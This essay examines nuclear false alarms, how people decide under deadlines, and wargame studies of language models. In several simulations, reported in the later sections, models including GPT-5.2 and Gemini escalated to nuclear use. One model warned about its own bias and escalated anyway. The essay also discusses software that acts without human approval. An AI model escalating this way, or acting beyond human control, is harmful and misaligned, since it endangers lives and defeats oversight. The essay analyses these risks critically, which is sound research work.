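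The alarm of 9 November 1979 was more convincing. Screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching, according to the National Security Archive. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* describes the pattern as an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. The warning appeared at NORAD, at the Pentagon's main and alternate command centres, and at Strategic Air Command, which then ran the bombers and ICBMs. The warning came from a test, and the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that simulated attack data had entered the computers that processed live warnings. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

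Missile crews went on heightened alert, bomber crews went to their aircraft, and at least ten fighters took off. The president's airborne command post also took off, without the president on board. The Union of Concerned Scientists says the doubt lasted six minutes, until satellite data failed to confirm any missiles. That is hard to reconcile with a National Security Archive headline, which states that NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an "attack was underway".

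On 3 June 1980, at about 2:26 a.m. in Washington, the display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. The staff telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, and the duty controller sent the bomber crews to start their engines. The display cleared, then showed ICBMs, and later the Pentagon's display showed submarine missiles. Hart and Goldwater report that all the command posts decided within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not build up as they would in a real attack, and the command posts were seeing different things. The Pentagon's duty officer still convened a threat assessment conference, to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no attack.

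The fault was in a 46-cent chip in the equipment that sent NORAD's messages to the other command posts. NORAD checked the lines by constantly sending messages in the format of an attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos, and NORAD's own staff had no display of the outgoing messages. On 6 June engineers ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false warnings came back. Bomber crews started their engines again, but the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that this time officers did not convene a threat assessment conference.

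One of these alarms nearly reached President Carter. Robert Gates, who had served on the White House staff, wrote that a military assistant, William Odom, woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles. Brzezinski decided to wait for confirmation before calling the president. Odom called back to say the number was 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. Gates dates this to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) gives 3 June 1980. The June date fits better because that alarm began in the middle of the night and the chip could have produced 2,200 by writing twos over zeros, although the 250 in Gates's version does not fit that pattern.

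The two remaining threat assessment conferences concerned real objects. In October 1979 a radar misidentified a rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit as a missile launch. In *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, Odom (1980) told Brzezinski that the Soviet Union had fired four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands in a training exercise in March 1980, and that the projected path of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

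### Soviet and Russian alarms

The best-known false alarm happened near Moscow on 26 September 1983. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, reconstructs it from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. A computer processing data from new Soviet warning satellites reported a missile launch from the United States, then several a few minutes later. The crew checked the equipment and software and found no malfunction, but the satellites' visual picture did not show the launches. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, reported that the alarm was false. He reasoned that an attack without warning was unlikely, that the Americans would not start a war with a handful of missiles, and that the system was too new to trust. Investigators later concluded that the software had misread the satellite signal in difficult lighting.

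Podvig calls the danger from the Petrov false alarm "somewhat exaggerated". His account contradicts Orlando's, as summarized by RTVI, in which Petrov prevented a war by not reporting the alarm to superiors who would almost certainly have ordered a launch. Podvig says the alarm went up the chain automatically, apparently as far as the General Staff, and Petrov's assessment followed it. Even if the General Staff had believed the alarm, the most consequential step would have been a "preliminary command", which made it physically possible to transmit a launch order. Leaders would then normally have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, as Soviet procedure provided. Podvig thinks the basic procedure is probably unchanged, although since 2020 Russian doctrine has explicitly allowed nuclear use on reliable data about a missile launch.

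The Soviet Union had a similar accident almost two years before the American test-data one. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East was showing the system to a visiting party official and ran the combat computer in training mode without telling his superiors. The training data showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached every higher command centre, including the General Staff. The early-warning army's command centre cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the projected impact.

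In January 1995 a Russian radar detected a large research rocket that Norwegian scientists had launched towards the North Pole. By all indications the warning system raised an alarm, and word of the launch reached a command centre in Moscow. President Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase to talk to the military leadership. Podvig doubts this, because no disinterested source with knowledge of the system confirmed it and there is some evidence that officials demonstrated the briefcase to Yeltsin the day after the launch. It is equally uncertain how long anyone in Moscow was in doubt. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice probably never reached the radar's operators.

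### How close these incidents came to war

Official verdicts on the American alarms differ. GAO reported in 1981 that the false messages "nearly caused an international crisis", and testified four years later that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States was in no way close to starting a nuclear war in June 1980, because people evaluated the faulty data correctly and prevented any irrevocable step. These verdicts are largely compatible, because starting a bomber's engines is a premature reaction but is still many decisions away from an attack.

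Scholars disagree more sharply about the role of luck. The London think tank Chatham House argues that the world "has, indeed, been lucky" and that individuals have several times prevented disaster, often by disobeying protocol. Bruno Tertrais (2017), in *“On the brink”—really?*, argues against crediting luck. According to an AI-generated abstract of his article, he examined 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents and found that the people in charge had, with rare exceptions, been careful, and that the incidents ranged from "not-so-close" to "very distant".

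Tertrais's view that the alarms described here did not come close to causing a launch is the more convincing one. None of them produced a launch order or, as far as anyone has shown, a serious discussion of one. Disobedience also played little part in preventing a launch. Petrov gave the assessment his post required, and the American officers telephoned each other and convened the conferences that their procedures prescribed.

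That record is weaker evidence of how the same checks would perform in a crisis, an objection Scott Sagan raises in *The Limits of Safety*, his 1993 study of accidents in the American nuclear forces. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he argues that the outcome could have been worse if a false alert had coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious political tension, when officers might have been more nervous and launched the bombers. He also objects that defence officials blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape instead of asking why the system let such small faults spread. The public record cannot settle how much risk remains. Andrew Bennett points out that secrecy leaves any list of close calls biased and incomplete, so it can at best help set a lower bound.

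Precautions taken during a false alarm can also look to the other side like preparations for an attack. In 1980 journalists asked whether Soviet officers might see American forces going on alert and do the same, setting off a chain reaction. An American defence official could only hope that the Soviet Union had similar safeguards.

### Why a second source counts for so much

Petrov's doubts about an attack out of nowhere were sound reasoning about probability. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of something after new evidence arrives, shows why. Let *p* be the chance, before any alarm, that an attack is under way at a given moment. Let *d* be the chance that a sensor raises an alarm if there is an attack, and *f* the chance that it raises one if there is not. Then:

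**chance that the attack is real, given an alarm = *p* × *d* / (*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)**

Suppose *p* is 1 in 10 million, *d* is 0.99 and *f* is 1 in 100,000. These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured *p*, and *d* and *f* are not public. In 10 million such moments there would be one real attack, which the sensor would almost certainly detect, and about 100 false alarms. An alarm from this very accurate sensor would therefore have only about a 1 per cent chance of being real.

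| Per 10 million moments | Alarms from real attacks | False alarms | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm, one sensor | 0.99 | 100 | about 1% |
| Calm, two independent sensors agree | 0.98 | 0.001 | about 99.9% |
| Calm, two sensors agree but share 1 in 100 errors | 0.98 | 1 | about 50% |
| Crisis, one sensor | 9,900 | 100 | about 99% |
| Crisis, one sensor alarms and an independent one does not | 99 | 100 | about 50% |

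A second sensor with the same accuracy raises the figure to about 99.9 per cent if its errors are independent of the first sensor's, because it would then repeat only one in 100,000 of the first sensor's false alarms. Dual phenomenology, the two-sensor rule, is meant to provide this independence. If the second sensor instead repeats one in 100 of the first sensor's false alarms, false agreement becomes a thousand times more common, and two matching alarms have only about a 50 per cent chance of being right.

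Political context affects the calculation through *p*. In the crisis rows *p* is 1 in 1,000, and a single alarm makes an attack about 99 per cent likely. The sensor still produces about 100 false alarms in 10 million moments, but an officer who calculates correctly now has reason to believe each one. If the second sensor detects nothing, the probability falls only to about 50 per cent in the crisis case, compared with about 1 in 10,000 in calm times. An officer can count this as evidence only once the missiles should be in the second sensor's view, which for a ground radar may take ten minutes or more.

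The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 show how warnings can stop being independent of one another even when the sensors work properly. The errors arose in NORAD's computers and communications equipment, after data from different sensors had come together. In November 1979, four command posts showed an attack, but their agreement did not confirm it because the same computers supplied all four. In both years, people found the error by checking data that had not passed through the faulty equipment. Satellites and one type of coastal radar sent data both to NORAD for analysis and directly to all four command posts, but the other sensors reported only to NORAD.

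Sensor fusion software, which combines readings from many sources into one picture, could repeat the problem of 1979 if every reading passes through the same program. Suppose two independent sensors feed a program that, once in 10 million calm moments, invents an attack that both appear to confirm. The chance that an attack is real when both sensors report one would then fall from the 99.9 per cent in the table to about 50 per cent. Greater accuracy would not make up for the loss of independence. If software cut the first sensor's false alarms to a tenth but made the second repeat one in a hundred of the first's errors, agreement between them would mean a 91 per cent chance of a real attack, well below the figure for two less accurate but independent sensors.

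Fusion can still be useful if someone keeps separate access to the original data and checks the combined picture against it. Two models trained on the same data might make the same mistakes, so a second AI system is not necessarily an independent source.

### Would faster processing have helped?

Slow computing was not the problem in any of the five best-known cases. In 1960 the radar needed a program that allowed for the Moon, and in 1983 the Soviet satellites needed one that could handle unusual light. Better software could have prevented both alarms, but a faster version of the existing software would only have raised them sooner. In 1995 the missing information was in a notice that Norway had already sent, and forwarding it would have helped more than any analysis of the radar track.

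The cases of 1979 and 1980 are harder for software that judges whether a missile track looks real. Such a program would have to be trained largely on simulated attacks, so it might well have classified the test data, which imitated a full attack, as real. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, suggests that AI could spot faulty sensors from unusual readings, but in both cases the sensors were working properly, so a tool that looked only at their readings would have found nothing wrong. A simple automatic comparison between what the sensors detected and what NORAD sent out would have exposed the chip's error almost at once. NORAD added such checks after June 1980, along with a display of its outgoing messages.

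The less famous alarms are better evidence for the value of faster and more accurate analysis. Software that recognised a decaying rocket body, or quickly narrowed the projected path of a Soviet test missile, might have spared senior officers both conferences. Agahi describes work on using machine learning to sort warnings this way, but she warns that such systems may lack the political and military context needed to judge whether a launch is a threat.

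A slower human check would have reduced the reaction in 1980. Strategic Air Command's duty officer had orders to alert the bomber force on any indication of an attack. After the incident, the command told the officer to first compare the sensors' own data with NORAD's version under most conditions. This delay is dangerous if the attack is real, because bombers on the ground have only minutes to escape. Hart and Goldwater also noticed an air of confusion after the officers had identified the data as false, and asked whether the staff could have handled a real attack that followed the false data. Better automatic checks would also help with this problem by clearing up the false alarm before a real warning arrived.

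Saving minutes elsewhere in the chain could make a false alarm more dangerous. In Blair's timetable, the first satellite signal arrives at minute 1 and the commander briefs the president at about minute 9. If officers took six minutes to resolve their doubts about the signal, as in 1979, they would finish by minute 7, before the briefing. If faster notification moved the briefing to minute 5, the president would hear of an attack that officers were about to dismiss. Brzezinski's night call shows the same risk on a smaller scale. Carter slept through it only because Brzezinski waited for confirmation and the third call came a minute before he was going to phone the president.

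Chambers and colleagues write that relieving time pressure "is not an end in itself" but a means to better decisions, and that bad assumptions and too much information can lead to miscalculation even without a deadline. In the false alarms, time was useful when someone used it to check a separate feed, telephone another command post or wait for data from a sensor that had not yet reported. Software that finished the first assessment two minutes sooner would allow more of this checking only if the procedure kept the briefing at the same time and gave the two minutes to the people doing the checks.

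## How people and language models decide under a nuclear deadline

No leader has had to respond to a confirmed nuclear attack while the missiles were still in flight, so the evidence on how a person would choose comes from past crises, laboratory experiments and simulations. Researchers have also put large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in the leader's place.

Much of this evidence mixes up three problems: having few minutes, feeling pressed to decide, and lacking information. Missiles and procedures determine how many minutes there are, so Blair's seven minutes are the same however calm the president is. Briefers who want an answer can make a president feel pressed even when it would be safe to wait for hours. A leader with an hour to spare may still lack the information to tell whether a launch is real.

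Each problem needs its own remedy. Faster software might give a president more minutes to decide, and training might make the president feel less hurried, but neither necessarily provides the missing information.

### Europe in 1914

In *The 1914 Case* (1965), the political scientist Ole Holsti analysed the messages that European leaders wrote in the weeks before the First World War. As the crisis deepened, the leaders wrote more often about the shortage of time and paid more attention to immediate consequences than to distant ones. They also came to believe that their own options were narrowing while their opponents still had room to avoid a war, and a government that believes this waits for the other side to give in.

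Some of the deadlines in 1914 were real. Austria-Hungary gave Serbia 48 hours to accept its demands, and Germany later gave Russia 12 hours to stop mobilising. Leaders who mentioned time more often may have had less of it, felt more hurried, or both. They also had a motive to claim they had no choice, since they were writing partly to persuade allies. Holsti's evidence shows that leaders felt they had fewer options as they felt more urgency, but it cannot show that one caused the other. The 1914 leaders had days to think, far longer than a president would have with missiles incoming.

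### Time pressure in the laboratory

Experiments can separate the effect of feeling rushed from the effect of having less time. In *Perceived Time Pressure and the Iowa Gambling Task*, DeDonno and Demaree (2008) used a card game where players must learn which decks pay best in the long run. They told some players that they had too little time and others that they had enough. Players who believed they were short of time did worse, even when they had as much time as the others.

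The psychologists John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson found in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (1988) that people facing real time limits first work faster, then look at less of the information, and switch to simpler rules when the limits are severe. They also found that a good rule of thumb can work better than a thorough method that people don't have time to finish. This supports the checklists and rehearsals that Chambers and colleagues recommend, because a president who has to simplify would do better with a rule chosen in advance.

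In *Tempus Fugit* (2013), Kocher, Pahlke and Trautmann had people choose between gambles with and without time pressure. Time pressure did not change their appetite for risk when they could only gain, but it made them more cautious when they could only lose. Every option in a nuclear attack involves losses, but it is unclear which is the cautious one, because a president might hold fire for fear of a false alarm or launch for fear of losing the missiles. The experiments also used small sums of money, so they are better evidence of how people handle information in a hurry than of whether a president would launch.

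### President for fifteen minutes

Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, and Moritz Kütt, of the University of Hamburg's peace research institute, have come closest to testing the launch decision. They used a virtual-reality simulation called The Nuclear Biscuit, after the nickname of the card that carries the president's codes. They ran one experiment and two controlled observations, collecting data from Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington between September and December 2021, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security.

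*A VR journey into the nuclear bunker offers chilling lessons* (D'Agostino, 2022) describes a virtual reality simulation in which each participant plays the president. An alarm sounds, aides take the president to a secure facility, and a digital clock counts down from 15 minutes. A voice from Strategic Command warns the president to decide before the time runs out. The retaliatory options would kill between 5 and 45 million people, according to IFSH's *15 Minutes to Save the World*. Riles's notes on a podcast interview with Weiner, *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, mention a limit of seven or eight minutes instead. Briefings during the countdown may account for the difference.

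Two-thirds of the participants launched, according to Riles, even when they had heard that the warning was uncertain or might be false. Kütt had earlier told the Guardian that "only very few decided not to respond", as quoted in ISPR's *'15 minutes to save the world'*. In the final figure, a third did not launch. The difference may be because Kütt was describing only the participants up to that point.

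In a summary from Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, Weiner and Kütt conclude that the results cast doubt on whether a president would decide rationally. The launch rate alone does not show this, because someone who believes retaliation prevents further attacks could have a reason to launch. The participants' reasoning is better evidence. Weiner says people fell back on the language and habits of nuclear institutions and tried to protect military assets instead of putting human survival first.

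The launch rate also does not measure the effect of the clock. Measuring that would require a second group that faced the same attack with the same information but had much more time. A third group could have 15 minutes but be told that submarines would survive and that the president was free to wait. The simulation, as D'Agostino describes it, combines a real time limit with a feeling of pressure, and participants told the researchers that they were also deciding under uncertainty. The voice from Strategic Command presents the end of the countdown as the deadline for any decision, not only for firing the silo missiles. Some participants may have launched because they believed this. Weiner and Kütt (2025) deposited transcripts in *Nuclear Biscuit* of what participants did and of the interviews afterwards, which could show how many thought they were free to wait.

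The list of options also affects what people choose. Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente, in *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, report that many people choose not to launch when the list includes that option, but most choose some form of retaliation when it doesn't, even if they are deeply uneasy about it. The paper gives no percentages and lists the study of choice sets by Weiner, Slovic and colleagues as a manuscript, so the size of the effect is uncertain. If the effect holds for presidents, whoever drafts the options has some influence over the decision, with or without a deadline.

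### Language models before deadlines

Early experiments with language models did not test time limits. Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024) summarises a study by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues in which five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, ran simulated countries. In each simulation, the same model controlled all eight countries, and each country chose up to three actions per turn from a list of 27 that ranged from trade agreements to nuclear launches. Each simulation started in one of three situations, which were peace, the aftermath of an invasion and the aftermath of a cyberattack.

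All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and some used nuclear weapons. A version of GPT-4 trained without reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers people rate highly, escalated the most. The five models are several generations old, so the study is more useful for its method than as a guide to current systems.

In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave language models and national security experts the same scenario of a crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and highly sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario. Payne mainly objects that such studies usually involve a single decision or a simplified game, so reputations cannot form.

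### Kenneth Payne's 21 games

Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, designed a longer game between two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. He used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against itself. Both sides moved at the same time. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, stated an intention and chose an action, which could differ from its stated intention.

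The models chose from 30 actions described in words. Payne scored these from −95 for complete surrender, through 0 for a return to the starting positions, to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. Nuclear use began at 450. Nine games had no deadline beyond a general limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won. The win counts in the table exclude games that models played against themselves.

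| Model | Wins, open-ended | Wins, deadline | Average action score, open-ended | Average action score, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |

Between the open-ended and deadline games, Claude's win rate fell from 100 to 33 per cent and GPT-5.2's rose from 0 to 75 per cent. Claude was about as aggressive in both kinds of game, but GPT-5.2's average score more than doubled, and the median of its highest score in each game rose from 175 to 900. GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold of nuclear use in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in all of its deadline games. Claude seems to have lost more often mainly because GPT-5.2 played differently against it. In one game, Claude was well ahead on turn 11 of 12 and took an unfulfilled nuclear threat as a sign that GPT-5.2's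 resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won.

GPT-5.2 never chose all-out nuclear war (1,000). It reached that level twice, after choosing 950 and 725, because the game included random accidents that replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one. Gemini was the only model to choose 1,000 deliberately, and it did so once in the tournament.

Payne accepts that 21 games are too few for robust statistical confidence in all his findings. If deadlines made no difference, chance would still divide Claude's eight wins this unevenly between the two kinds of game about 6 per cent of the time. The figure for GPT-5.2 is also about 6 per cent, but the two results are not independent, because half of Claude's games were against GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 also played Gemini, the weaker opponent overall, more often in the deadline games. That does not explain the whole reversal,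 because Claude beat GPT-5.2 in all three of their open-ended games and lost all three with deadlines.

### Was it the deadline?

More seriously, no scenario in the main comparison was run both with and without a deadline, so Payne acknowledges in a footnote that he cannot fully separate the effect of time from the effect of the scenario's story. The scenarios with deadlines were also more alarming in other ways, as their instructions show.

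| Scenario | Deadline | What the instructions told the models | GPT-5.2's highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alliance test | None | Allies will defect if you look weak | 125–250 |
| Power transition | None | A rising power is challenging the leading one | 175–450 |
| Resource race | 15 turns | Whoever holds more territory at the end takes everything | 450–725 |
| Standoff | 12 turns | One side is weaker in conventional forces and must rely on nuclear deterrence | 850–950 |
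| Regime survival | 20 turns | Defeat destroys the country's political system, so consider all options | 725–1,000 |
| First strike | 15 turns | The enemy is about to attack, and whoever strikes first will probably survive | 950–1,000 |

The first-strike instructions tell the model that success requires decisive nuclear action. A model that used nuclear weapons in that scenario may have been following these instructions, regardless of the deadline. The timing of the moves supports this reading. Gemini chose all-out war on turn 4 of 15, and one of GPT-5.2's two accidents came on turn 5 of the same scenario, both well before the deadline. Half of the twelve deadline games ended more than two turns before time ran out.

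The resource race is the best evidence that deadlines themselves mattered, because its instructions do not mention nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2 escalated less there than in the other deadline scenarios, but still reached or passed the highest level of its open-ended games. On the last turn of one game it was behind, wrote that "there is no future turn to recover", used a nuclear weapon and won. Even this scenario does not isolate the effect of the deadline, because it also had a winner-takes-all prize. Payne mentions in passing that GPT-5.2 held back in earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario, which had no enforced deadline. Those rounds would be the closest thing to a controlled comparison, but he says little about them, and his list of the nine open-ended games does not include the scenario.

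The rules also encouraged escalation. On each turn, the side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory, in proportion to the gap between the two actions. Fighting wore down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths did not count towards the result. A player who was behind on the last turn therefore had a strong incentive to act drastically. The models never chose any of the eight concessions on the list. Payne finds this puzzling and somewhat alarming, but their reluctance to concede is easier to understand in a game won by gaining territory.

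A deadline in this game also differs from a deadline in the White House. The models had a limited number of turns, but on each turn they went through the same steps of assessment, prediction and choice whether or not the game had a deadline. Payne therefore tested what models choose when they have few moves left, not how they reason when hurried. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) calls the result "the deadline effect", but it is safer to say only that GPT-5.2 escalated much further when the instructions combined a deadline with higher stakes.

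### The objection from wargaming

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, object to a different use of such experiments, as previews of a human crisis. They consider this a category error. Ankit Panda studies nuclear escalation at the Carnegie Endowment, and Andrew Reddie is a wargaming expert at Berkeley. They argue that a wargame is a way to study human judgement. Its players bring professional habits, private beliefs and a tolerance for risk shaped by their careers, and the discussion afterwards shows why they acted as they did. When models play each other, the results are data about models. Panda and Reddie acknowledge that Payne's own claims are more cautious than the headlines about his work.

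Panda and Reddie also doubt that the escalation is surprising. Models learn from published writing on nuclear strategy, which has much more on threats and resolve than on how to accept a defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments add to the imbalance because deterrence gives them a reason to publicly sound more willing to use nuclear weapons than they are in private. This explanation is plausible, but Panda and Reddie admit that it is hard to know why a model behaves as it does. GPT-5.2's restraint in the open-ended games also shows that the published record does not always push every model towards escalation.

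They appear to misread Payne as saying that reinforcement learning from human feedback makes models more prone to escalate. He hypothesizes instead that this training made GPT-5.2 more restrained, up to a threshold that a deadline could overcome. The 2024 result fits his hypothesis better, since the model without the training escalated most, but neither study isolated the training from other differences between models.

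Their main objection is sound, because we cannot infer from Payne's results whether a president would launch. Comparing those results with the two-thirds of people who launched in virtual reality would be meaningless, since the people were responding to an incoming attack and the models were competing for territory. But the objection is weaker when the question is how a model would behave as an adviser, because someone choosing a model for that job needs data about models.

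### A model that drafts advice

Panda and Reddie think language models can be useful in wargames for writing scenarios, suggesting how an adversary might respond and sorting through notes afterwards. A tool that drafted assessments and options for a real leader would do similar work with far more at stake. Payne's experiment is only indirect evidence about such a tool, because his models played leaders trying to win rather than advising a person who would make the decision. His results therefore do not show that a model would recommend a launch, or that a president would follow the recommendation. Whether a president would follow it also depends on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

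The game results also do not show which model would give the best advice. GPT-5.2 mostly avoided using nuclear weapons and lost every open-ended game against the other models, but a government might prefer an adviser that would give up territory to avoid a nuclear war.

The results give a reason to test how a model's advice changes with the wording of its instructions. In a real crisis those instructions would almost certainly mention time, and how they did so could affect the advice. "The first warheads land in 14 minutes" describes the attack, while "The president must decide within 7 minutes" adds a deadline that applies only to launching the silo missiles. A proper test would use one scenario with fixed goals and information, change only the sentence about time, and run each wording many times. The testers would need to repeat it for every new version of the model, because good behaviour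 without a deadline is weak evidence that the model will behave well under one.

Testers should also assess a model's recommendation separately from the reasoning that accompanies it. In the regime-survival scenario, GPT-5.2 wrote that the existential framing and time pressure might push its assessments towards the worst case. Six turns later it chose a campaign of nuclear strikes, which it described as controlled and limited to military targets. A leader with minutes to read might find the model's warning about its own bias reassuring, although the warning did not stop it from escalating.

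The findings about people suggest that leaving "do not launch" off a list makes them more likely to retaliate. If so, officials should not let a model decide whether to include it. Slovic and colleagues want "do not launch" and "pause and verify" to appear on the same page and in the same format as the strike options. Officials could write both into a fixed template before any crisis and have the model fill in only the facts around them.

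## The OODA loop and whether speed helps in a nuclear crisis

Much of the military enthusiasm for faster decisions goes back to a theory of air combat. John Boyd, an American fighter pilot, described conflict as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, now known as the OODA loop. In the usual reading, whoever completes the cycle faster wins. White (2026), an official at the US Army War College, writes that for two generations the loop has shaped how the American military thinks about decisions. If the usual reading is right and also holds for nuclear weapons, an AI system that shortens the cycle gives its owner an advantage regardless of how the leader uses the minutes saved.

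### Boyd's briefings

Boyd taught through slide talks that he kept revising. Air University Press published a set of 327 slides as *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018), two decades after his death. The book starts from the dogfight. Boyd wanted a fighter that could gain and lose energy faster than the enemy's plane and turn more tightly, so that its pilot could change manoeuvre before the other pilot adjusted to the last one. He then looked for the same pattern in ground warfare, from the Mongols to the German blitzkrieg and modern guerrillas.

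Observing means taking in information, such as the position of the enemy's plane. Orienting means making sense of it. The pilot then decides what to do and acts, which changes the situation, and the cycle begins again. Boyd calls orientation the most important part of the loop because it shapes how people observe, decide and act. He describes it as a set of images and impressions of the world, built from genetic heritage, cultural tradition, past experience and unfolding events. In 1983, for example, Petrov's belief that nobody would start a nuclear war with a handful of missiles shaped how he interpreted the computer's report of launches.

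Getting inside an opponent's loop means changing the situation too quickly or unpredictably for the opponent to make sense of it. The opponent then keeps responding to a situation that no longer exists. Boyd's stated goal is to confuse the other side so much that it both overreacts and underreacts.

The slides partly support the usual reading. An early one recommends operating "at a faster tempo or rhythm than our adversaries", but calls getting inside their loop better still. *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, a blog post on the idea's history, explains how the simpler version took hold. Boyd was using the term by the mid-1970s but never wrote down what the loop was. In 1989 he still described it as four steps in sequence, and he did not sketch the fuller version until the early 1990s.

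Even in the 1987 slides, Boyd wants a force to act more inconspicuously and more irregularly, not only more quickly. He warns that variety and rapidity without harmony and initiative lead a force into confusion and eventually chaos. Grant Hammond, who edited the book, writes in his introduction that rapidity for Boyd included knowing when to slow down.

A related post, *Speed versus Quickness*, imagines a contest in which side B has the faster cycle but side A has the initiative, because only A can follow its opponent's thinking. The post allows that B's speed might win back the initiative if A failed to press its advantage, so in this account speed has some value, but less than understanding the opponent.

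### The argument for AI in command

Military writers now use the loop to explain why commanders need AI. The Hague think tank HCSS (2025) links Boyd's ideas to the growing use of AI in surveillance and command, and to the hope of outmanoeuvring opponents through faster decision cycles.

In *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power* (2026), Elise Annett, a researcher at the US National Defense University, starts from the claim that events on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in computer networks now move faster than people can follow unaided. She argues that AI can combine the data and estimate how different courses of action would turn out, so a commander can commit forces sooner. Each early commitment, in her account, removes some of the opponent's options, which makes the opponent more predictable and less able to adapt.

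Annett, writing about military competition in general, says that faster commitment can "compress opportunities for political intervention". On a battlefield, that may mean that an enemy government cannot rescue its army in time. In a nuclear crisis, it would be alarming because political leaders may be the only people able to stop the escalation. Annett wants a person in direct control of decisions that risk escalation, so her argument is not a case for launching missiles faster.

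Murray, Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 1*, bring the argument closer to Boyd by adding that commanders have to stay in step with events as well as move quickly. In the contest over what people believe, opinions keep shifting while a headquarters works through its procedure. A decision based on opinion at one moment may be out of date before it is carried out, while a slower, more careful one may come too late.

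White describes where the pursuit of speed could lead. Software first merges observation and orientation into a single act of recognition, as in the F-35 fighter, which combines data from several sensors into one picture on the pilot's visor. The next generation of tools predicts what the enemy will do. In the last stage, which White calls "predict-act", the system acts without a further human decision once its confidence in a prediction passes a level that a person set in advance. Some ship defences against missiles already work this way.

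A reader replying to White objects that the merged picture improves observation, not orientation, and that orientation determines which anomalies people notice and whether they will give up a mistaken view. Boyd's own slides support the objection. He complained that the military responded to command failures, such as the 1980 attempt to rescue American hostages from Iran, with more sensors, more computers and more "fusion centers". He thought the remedy was shared understanding between people.

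### When speed is an advantage

Speed helps a fighter pilot when the fight has many moves, the pilot can usually correct a mistake on the next move, and a confused enemy is easier to shoot down. A nuclear crisis only partly meets these conditions.

A leader deciding whether to launch on warning has one move. A regional war with limited nuclear use could involve several, so Boyd's theory fits it better. But the faster side benefits from repeated moves only if it learns something between them. Suppose one government completes a cycle in an hour and its rival needs six hours to confer and reply. The faster government can make five more moves before it gets an answer to the first. In a tank battle, those would be five more blows against an enemy still reacting to the first. If the first move was a warning or an offer, the government learns nothing from the later ones about whether the rival would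 have accepted it, and they may persuade the rival that the offer was a trick. RTVI reports that Nathan Orlando, drawing on earlier theorists, counts time, communication and the ability to reassess a situation among the main elements of deterrence.

Repeated moves can also make an error worse if machines on both sides respond to each other. White's example is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when trading algorithms wiped about a trillion dollars off American share prices within minutes. He fears that a faulty sensor could set off one nuclear power's automated system, which would then set off the other's. His scenario requires both sides to let software take military action without a person's approval, so it is an argument against giving software that power rather than against faster analysis. The comparison understates the danger, because share prices recovered most of their losses the same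 day.

A nuclear crisis may also leave no chance to recover from a mistake, because nobody can recall an ICBM the way a pilot can reverse a wrong turn. Speed is therefore more valuable in steps that officers can undo, such as waking the president, connecting advisers or starting bomber engines, than in the launch order. Officers cannot fully undo even those steps if the rival has seen them and drawn conclusions.

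White proposes making restraint the automatic response to uncertainty and requiring near-certainty from the software in an ambiguous crisis. Restraint is a sensible default. Requiring near-certainty is a weaker safeguard, because software can report high confidence and still be wrong, as the Greenland radar system did in 1960 when it mistook the Moon for a missile attack.

The enemy's confusion is the condition that transfers least well to a nuclear crisis. Boyd wanted to surround an opponent with "uncertainty, doubt, mistrust, confusion, disorder, fear, panic" until the opponent could no longer cope. A tank commander who panics may retreat or surrender, and either underreacting or overreacting can leave an opening for the attacker. But a nuclear-armed leader who panics and overreacts may launch nuclear weapons.

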